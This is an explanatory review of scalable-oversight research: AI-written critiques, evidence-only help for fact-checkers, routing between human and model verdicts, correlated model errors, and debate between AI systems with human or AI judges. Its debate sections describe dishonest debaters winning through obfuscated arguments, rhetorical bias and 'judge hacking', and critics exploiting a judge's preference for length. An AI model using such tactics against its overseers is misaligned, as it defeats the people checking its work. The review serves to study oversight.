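In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) explain why AI critiques could help even on tasks that are too hard for the reviewer alone. Confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it, so people who can't judge a whole program may still be able to judge a criticism of it. They could train a model to write good critiques and then rely on those critiques when judging harder work. This requires the model to notice errors that the reviewer misses, and the reviewer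 to tell good critiques from bad ones.

### Early experiments with critiques

Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to find flaws in short summaries of longer texts. Labelers who saw up to eight critiques written by a model reported about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. To check that labelers weren't just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques, so even with help they missed more than half of these flaws. The share of their criticisms that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed (73% and 71%).

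The model that wrote the critiques also wrote some of the summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own work increased faster than the difficulty did. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could classify an answer as flawed but not explain the flaw, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. So a reviewer who sees no serious criticism can't assume that the model detected no problem.

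In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and the critic caught substantially more of them than other contractors, who spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program and could run it. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the fact that the reviewers wrote shorter comments and didn't know particular software libraries.

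The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more spurious ones. Contractors who edited the critic's draft wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working unaided. Their reviews were no more thorough than the critic's own, but contained fewer nonexistent problems. They mostly removed the critic's comments or left them unchanged, and seldom added new ones, so they mainly reduced false alarms rather than finding errors the critic had missed.

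McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged. Without an answer key, it is also unclear whether the critique revealed a real error or led the contractor to accept a false one.

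The two sets of bugs in the main experiment don't show how well a critic finds the errors that matter most for overseeing stronger systems, namely those that models tend to make and people tend to miss. People had written the inserted bugs, so the critic was less likely to share the mistake, although contractors made the test harder by trying to choose bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts. A labeler had already caught the naturally occurring bugs. The researchers warn that critics could also introduce consistent biases of their own into training data.

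### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI's help are useful. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, compared with 75.1% for individual people who could search the web. The researchers then took the 280 sentences on which its repeated verdicts agreed least and showed different groups of people different parts of its output.

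Unaided people judged 69% of these sentences correctly. Of the nine kinds of help, only the search results together with the selected quotations reliably improved this, to 73%. The improvement came mainly from cases where the fact-checker was right, in which people who saw the quotations scored 79%, compared with 71% for unaided people. When the fact-checker was wrong, people who saw the quotations scored 64% and unaided people scored 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when it was right, but lowered it significantly below that of unaided people when it was wrong.

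The evidence may have done no harm because a quotation can be accurate and relevant even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The result also fits the earlier Wikipedia experiment by Si and colleagues, in which people caught fewer of the AI's errors after reading its explanation than after reading the source.

The benefit didn't last. By a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to change as reviewers improve.

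### When the helper's answer is wrong

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested two other kinds of help on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 69% of the test questions correctly, while the majority answer from people without specialist training was correct on 50%. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's accuracy on those questions.

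People improved by 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly, which accounted for nearly all the reliable gain. On questions it had answered incorrectly, they improved by 5 points, which could be due to chance, though the experiment had too few questions to rule out a real benefit.

The other method had the model divide each question into subtasks, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to people. This helped with long stories and factual searches but not with detecting deception. When asked whether an assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening. None concerned the assistant's behaviour, so people could complete them all without considering the original question.

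The largest of these studies is Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including agents' unsafe plans, deceptive messages and factual questions. The researchers measured people's accuracy separately for items that a model got wrong and items that it got right:

q₀ = P(person right | model wrong)

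q₁ = P(person right | model right)

q₀ is the catch rate for the model's errors when there are only two possible answers. It is a stricter measure when there are more, because the person has to give the right answer as well as reject the wrong one.

In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. In another, Gemini 3 Flash split the item into subtasks. The table uses the most common answer among three people. The q₁ values are calculated from the published results.

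| Help | Compared with | Accuracy on all items | q₀ | q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

When people were given candidate answers, their overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Sonnet got 347 of 1,000 items wrong. People without help answered 127 of those correctly, while people with candidate answers got only about 71 right.

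As a rough estimate that treats every item as having two possible answers, d′ was about 0.4 without help. With help, it was 0.2 for candidate answers and 0.5 for subtasks. The criterion c rose from about 0.5 to between 0.9 and 1.0, which suggests that people mainly became more inclined to agree with the model, as in several of the persuasion experiments.

Agreeing with a model that is usually right can be a good policy for someone who only wants a correct answer. But an overseer needs to catch the cases where the model is wrong, and this kind of help removed the most information in those cases. If companies trained models on the assisted verdicts, they would reward more of the model's existing mistakes.

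One item from a deception test shows how this can happen. A trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and then mentioned the tip in its report to its manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three people who judged it without help agreed. Three other people saw candidate answers, including the correct one, and all called the report deceptive. They followed the model's preferred answer even though they were less confident than the unaided group.

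### Differences between tasks

The effect of help varied widely between tasks. Candidate answers and subtasks each raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently, where people did poorly without help. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions. On detailed unsafe plans for a household robot, people were right 90% of the time without help, 81% with candidate answers and 85% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help, so help made people more likely to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

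These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record that people were randomly assigned. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, so that result may partly reflect who they were. On the factual questions, the assistants had no web search, although the models used for comparison did. The comparison also uses answers Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw.

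Even so, q₀ fell by a similar amount with both methods. When the researchers weighted the eight datasets equally and looked at individual reviewers, accuracy on the models' errors fell by 11 to 13 points. Differences between the groups could more easily explain a surprising result on one dataset than this whole pattern, but measuring the effect properly would require a randomised trial.

### Choosing between human and AI verdicts

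Instead of helping people decide, a developer can collect separate verdicts from people and a model, and then choose which to use for each item. Researchers call this routing or hybridisation. If the router always chose a correct verdict when there was one, its accuracy would be

P(model right) + P(person right and model wrong)

Perfect routing between Sonnet and unaided people would have a ceiling of 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%, nearly 13 points above the model alone. But on a two-option question, someone who guesses will be right on half the model's errors by luck, and the ceiling includes all of those guesses. A real router also has to avoid sending people the 15.5% of items on which Sonnet was right and they were wrong.

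Routing uncertain cases to people has worked in one fairly favourable setting. When Jain and colleagues used people's majority verdicts on the 280 uncertain sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts on the rest, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the human reviewers were given evidence. The fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and on the sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the fact-checker.

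On more varied tasks, the gains nearly disappeared. The best method tested by Xu and colleagues was 0.4 points more accurate than the model alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test data for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the more accurate of the two sources. Some datasets did benefit, such as the factual questions, where one rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 81% to 86% by using unaided human answers on some items.

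The main obstacle is that models can be confidently wrong. When one of Sonnet's answers was right and another wrong, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the study by Xu and colleagues, confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones on the deception tasks. Shi and colleagues found that three routing methods all missed the same 59% or so of useful human corrections on the robot-safety and deception datasets, but only 3% to 4% on the others. In 39 cases involving unsafe robot plans, people were right but the router did not use their answers because all five of Sonnet's answers gave the same wrong verdict.

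### When models share mistakes

The studies by Jain, Xu and Shi measured errors made by the AI helper itself or a closely related version of it. Using a different model as the helper may not solve this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors alone. With a critic, the reviewer catches 90% of the errors it points out but only 25% of the others, because a critique that doesn't mention an error reassures the reviewer. A critic that finds half the errors raises the overall catch rate to about 58%, while one that finds a tenth of them lowers it to about 32%. In this example, the critic has to find more than about 23% of the errors to help. These must be errors made by the system under review, which a similar model may be especially likely to miss.

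*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. But models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Errors in the answer keys might explain part of this trend, since the best models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

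Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)]

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 4.2%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 only lowers it to 3.3%.

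In their experiments with 15 models, using one way of reading each model's judgment from its internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another way of reading the judgments, pairs from different families did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). How often each model was wrong affected these rates more than whether the two came from the same family.

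Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and that the models still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training.

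People may be a better source of independent judgments than a second model. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Gemini's, but that either model's errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with those of unaided people. Kohli also found that human annotators were more independent of each other than models were. But that comparison is biased towards people, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

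### What it costs to keep a reviewer's judgment independent

Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict seems to protect their judgment, but it also helps them less when the AI is right, by about seven points in the fact-checking study. The method also requires evidence that is independent of the model's argument and that the reviewer can understand. A reviewer can check a date against a quotation, but a new research result or a long-term plan may have no such source.

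Hiding only the model's preference doesn't seem to be enough to help people catch its errors. Shi and colleagues randomised the order of the candidate answers and hid the model's confidence. When the model's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates still chose the right one only 11% of the time on one deception test and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. The rationales may have revealed the model's preference, or people may have been drawn to the same wrong answer on their own.

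Splitting a question into subtasks keeps people's judgment independent of the model only if they have something left to decide. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model left people about 20% of the subtasks, and the help wasn't concentrated on questions the model had got right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks on cultural questions, so people were mostly checking its answers. The studies used different models and questions, so the difference in results might have other causes.

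A stricter option is for people to judge the output without seeing any AI advice, and for someone else to compare their verdicts with the AI's. This gives reviewers no chance to abandon a correct answer, unlike asking them to decide before they see the advice, which showed no benefit in the heart-sound trial. But they lose the help on items where the model is right, which added 7 to 12 points in the study by Shi and colleagues. Good human verdicts may also need several reviewers. In the fact-checking study, combining an average of five or six people's ratings per sentence raised accuracy from 75% to 81%. The comparison then leaves many disagreements to settle. In the study by Shi and colleagues, either Sonnet or the unaided group was right, but not both, on 28% of items.

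A different kind of check may add more than another review by a similar model. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an AI auditor from a different company read programs that had passed their visible tests. Across eight readings, it flagged 30% of the programs with hidden defects and 16% of the correct ones, a d′ of only about 0.5. For scientific reports, Dong compared the auditor with a simple program that traced each number back to its source. The program flagged all 49 reports whose numbers didn't match their sources, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared everywhere. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

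Of 140 faulty datasets, a program based on the data's documentation flagged 92, the AI auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. Their errors overlapped less because they worked in different ways. But such a program can only check what somebody thought to specify, and both methods missed the other 28.

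## Whether debate between AI systems helps human judges

A reviewer who reads an AI critique still has to decide whether it is right. In a debate, the other side can answer the critique, and the reviewer (called a judge in these experiments) decides which side has the better case.

### The procedure and its central assumption

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. It works like this:

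1. Two AI debaters see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most true and useful things.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes winning arguments more likely.

The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge only has to follow the dispute, not answer the question.

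A debate can be short because it follows a single line of disagreement. Suppose a debater gives a false count of the prime numbers up to about a million. If it also has to give a count for each half of the range, at least one of those must be false, and the opponent can challenge it. After 20 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In theory, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle a vast class of problems this way, including who wins a long board game with perfect play. But the proof of this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last step right.

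Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it named the digit correctly 59% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 89% of the time. However, the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and there is rarely such a safeguard when debaters argue in words.

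### Flaws that neither debater can find

In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, people acted as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. The researchers found and fixed several ways to cheat. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They fixed this by saving a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so that the opponent could question a version that did not know where the debate was heading.

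They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with so many steps that neither debater can locate the flaw, even if both know there is one. For example, a quick test can show that a number has factors even when the number is too large for anyone to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below some value and that there are none above it. At least one of these is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The same problem recurs each time the debate splits a range again.

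The judge then sees one debater who says every step is sound and another who says some step must be wrong but can't say which. An honest argument can look the same, because a dishonest opponent can make that complaint about any long proof. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is flawed, a judge would have to check 500 at random for an even chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise the factoring trick. But they were able to construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and saw no way to tell these from honest ones. They don't report how often such arguments won. They think the problem arises because an expert can be rightly confident from long experience without having any argument that a layperson could check step by step.

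### What later theory assumes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by giving the debaters different jobs. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover's reward in each round depends on the size of the error it correctly identifies.

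Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true claim, and it gains little because the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the estimator no longer has to find the flaw to win.

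But an estimator could also cast doubt on a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. For an honest prover to win, the theory needs two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being answered differently, then

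P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ·ε

where a low ρ means a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Reversing a quarter of the supporting studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs ten claims to be true at once, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each is enough for one of them always to be wrong.

Stability affects the average reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover. With d levels of splitting, this reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three levels, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The smaller the guaranteed reward, the more computation the estimator needs to stop a dishonest prover from earning as much.

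If an argument isn't stable, the estimator can still defeat false claims, but true ones may also lose, which makes the procedure less useful but no less safe. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. Doubly-efficient debate, an older alternative, avoids obfuscation by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, but this gives up the advantage of following a single line of disagreement.

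Nobody has measured how many real arguments are stable. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check this way. The theory also assumes that the human's final verdict is correct, which only experiments can test.

### Early experiments with human judges

The first experiments used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of some 5,000 words. Some had only the story, some also had relevant quotations, and some had the quotations and an argument for each answer. The quotations made people more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't help any further.

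That might have been because the arguments didn't respond to each other. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Judges with only the story and quotations were right 75% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. Those who also read both rounds of arguments were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

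Results improved when only the debaters could see the text. In that setting, Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or person argues for one answer, right or wrong. Debate led to more accurate verdicts, according to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AI models also helped in this setting, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In earlier experiments, one-sided persuasion made judges less accurate when the answer being argued for was wrong, so having an opponent seems to matter.

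### Debates about facts

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19. Thirty-four people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, using reference sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and went from 61% to 60% with consultancy.

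The consultancy average combines two large, opposite effects, which can be calculated from the detailed results. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right verdict, but fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. People's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed, at 0.6 before and 0.7 after. Their criterion for rejecting the consultant's answer rose from zero to about 0.7, which means they mostly became readier to agree with it. Assuming judges had no general leaning towards "true" or "false", debate raised d′ from about 0.7 to 1.1.

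Debate's benefit over consultancy was clearest for people with mainstream views, at 15 percentage points. For sceptics it was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 sessions of each kind provide less evidence than 448 independent sessions would.

Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one claim. Their experiments, published in October 2026, involved 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges in each group started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither of which had a text hidden from the judge, then argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

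| Experiment | Debaters | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | 75% | 72% | Not tested |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, and consultancy brought no improvement. But the percentages imply that only about 90 people judged these debates and 80 judged consultancies, so the final nine-point gap between the groups could be due to chance. The debate group also started well below 50%, so some of its improvement may only reflect bad first guesses.

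Judges were right somewhat more often when they were confident. Across two of the debate conditions, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but this would leave many questions undecided.

### When one side changes its rhetoric

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can gain an advantage unrelated to being right. They used AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, they altered one side's rhetoric to exploit a known bias in human judgment, sometimes for the side that was right and sometimes for the side that was wrong.

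Among 369 judges, the changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If an effect of that size carried over and only the dishonest side used such rhetoric, it could cancel a gain like the 7 points that debate added to accuracy in the COVID-19 experiment. Training would presumably teach both sides to use it, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effects would then cancel out.

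The figure is probably too high for rhetorical changes in general, because Liu and colleagues kept only the altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. It might be too low for a debater that has trained against human judges, since nobody had optimised these arguments that way. Only 30% of the judges who were asked could tell which side had been altered. Those who could were less likely to favour that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others), though they may have been more careful readers.

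Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so differences in difficulty between the stories could explain part of this gap. If the order itself matters, developers could show the debate in one order to some judges and in the other order to the rest.

### Why the results differ

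Much of the difference between these results is explained by whether the debaters had information that the judges lacked. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could look at the story, and quotations had already given them much of what they needed. Where debate worked, the debaters knew things from a text or from training that the judges didn't. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in the reading experiments weakens when judges can see the passage.

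This limits what we can conclude from the experiments about overseeing a more capable system. A judge can use a missing fact once a debater reveals it, but may gain nothing from hearing more of an argument they lack the ability to follow. Even a missing fact helps only if the judge has some reason to believe it. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

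Judges' prior beliefs affect how much they can improve. A group that starts at 41% can improve by dropping false beliefs, while one that starts at 75% needs to learn something new. The difference between mainstream and sceptical judges suggests that prior beliefs also affect who benefits.

Whether debate helps judges also depends on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues report that in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. If one debater is much better than the other, the verdict may depend more on skill than on which side is right. Using two copies of the same model makes the sides more evenly matched, but both copies may miss the same flaw.

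The choice of comparison can decide whether debate seems worthwhile. A consultant in these experiments is wrong about half the time, which is far more often than most AI systems that people rely on. Suppose that a consultant argued for the right verdict in a share p of cases and that people responded as they did in the COVID-19 experiment. Their accuracy would be

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

Once p, the probability that the consultant is right, is above about 0.7, judges would make more correct decisions with consultancy than with debate, where their accuracy is 70%. They would still catch fewer errors. Suppose the AI were wrong 10% of the time and debate judges did equally well whichever side was right. About 7.7% of the answers judges accepted would then be wrong with consultancy, compared with 4.5% with debate. But judges would reject 30% of correct answers with debate, compared with 16% with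 consultancy.

Consultancy also shows judges only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tried a stronger comparison called double consultancy, in which an AI judge reads a separate case for each answer but the two sides never respond to each other. This closed most of the gap with debate. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the counter-arguments in Parrish and colleagues' experiment didn't help either. Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from hearing an opposing case, and little from the back-and-forth that the theory depends on.

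### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, in which each verdict also changes how the debaters argue next time. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained alone learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. They also trained the model in two roles, writing solutions and criticising them. The judge read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

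With the critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the model trained alone and 77.3% for one trained with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more when there is no answer key to show when to stop training. Weakening the judge led to faster exploitation, but letting the writer reply to the critic made up for it.

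Debate still gave the critic an incentive to exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate by taking advantage of the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a word limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players. They cite a similar experiment by another group, in which solutions became more accurate while exploitation by the critic got worse.

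Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps, without training any of the models. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a second acted as the critic and either agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was fairer than most because the first model still defended an answer it had chosen itself when there was no critic.

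Debate improved verdicts in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting wrong solutions is the error that matters most in training. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two combinations that didn't improve, judges did much less checking of their own once there was a critic. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the three that improved also involved the most capable models.

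### Why AI judges may not stand in for people

All these training results come from AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges and people, and the results differed. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

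The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they could learn less from the debate, and a good argument for the wrong side could reduce their accuracy more. When the researchers instructed models to hold false beliefs, debate usually corrected few of those beliefs. This result may reflect how models follow instructions more than how people change their minds.

An AI judge can also be more accurate than people and still be a poor substitute for them. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But in training, debaters learn to exploit the particular mistakes their judge makes. A word limit that protects an AI judge from long critiques might do little for a person with different weaknesses.

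Training with debate requires far more verdicts than people have time to give, so Irving and colleagues proposed letting a reward model judge most debates. That model would tend to copy people's systematic errors and could add its own.

### Panels and predictable mistakes

Irving and colleagues suggested using a majority vote of several judges to reduce individual bias. This works when judges make different mistakes. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. But adding judges makes the vote less accurate when a question misleads most people. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29%.

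Carro and colleagues combined verdicts they had already collected from their human judges to estimate how panels would have done. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges had more weight, it rose from 46% to 65%. The researchers didn't report a direct test of panels against single judges. Discussing the case in small groups didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

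Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Making the panel agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, but the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas.

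A capable debater could do more damage by seeking out judges' mistakes than by waiting for them. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. In debates that split a question into smaller ones, a debater can partly control which claim the judge finally sees. Suppose a judge assesses 95% of such claims correctly, and a dishonest debater has 50 independent ways to defend a false answer, each ending in a different claim. If the debater can predict the judge's mistakes, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one defense that the judge will wrongly accept.

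Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries as a possible defence, since a debater would then need a claim that misleads most of the members. The jurors would have to make different mistakes, and people with different backgrounds may not. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claim a debater can steer it towards, not just do well on average. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the researchers assigned the statements that the debaters defended, so the debaters had no chance to look for such a claim.

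## What carries over from today's models to stronger ones

The catch rates in these experiments are specific to the people and models studied. To predict the rate for a stronger model, we need to know which of the factors that affect catch rates will change, and by how much.

### What changes as models improve

At least five things change as models become more capable. The error rate e falls on any fixed set of tasks, but people give stronger models harder tasks, so e may fall much less on the work the models do. The remaining errors are probably harder to see, and models also get more persuasive. AI help for reviewers improves too, which is the main change in their favour. The volume of work also grows, while each reviewer has the same number of hours.

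These changes have opposing effects, and a variation on the earlier example shows how they can combine. In that example, reviewers checked 1,000 outputs, of which 20% were wrong, and caught 60% of the errors. Suppose a stronger model is wrong only 5% of the time, but its errors are subtler, so the same reviewers catch only 20% of them. They still reject 10% of the correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Original model | Stronger model |
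|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 120 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 80 | 40 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 80 | 95 |
| Residual error | 10% | 4.5% |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 120 of 200 (60%) | 10 of 105 (10%) |
| d′ | 1.5 | 0.4 |

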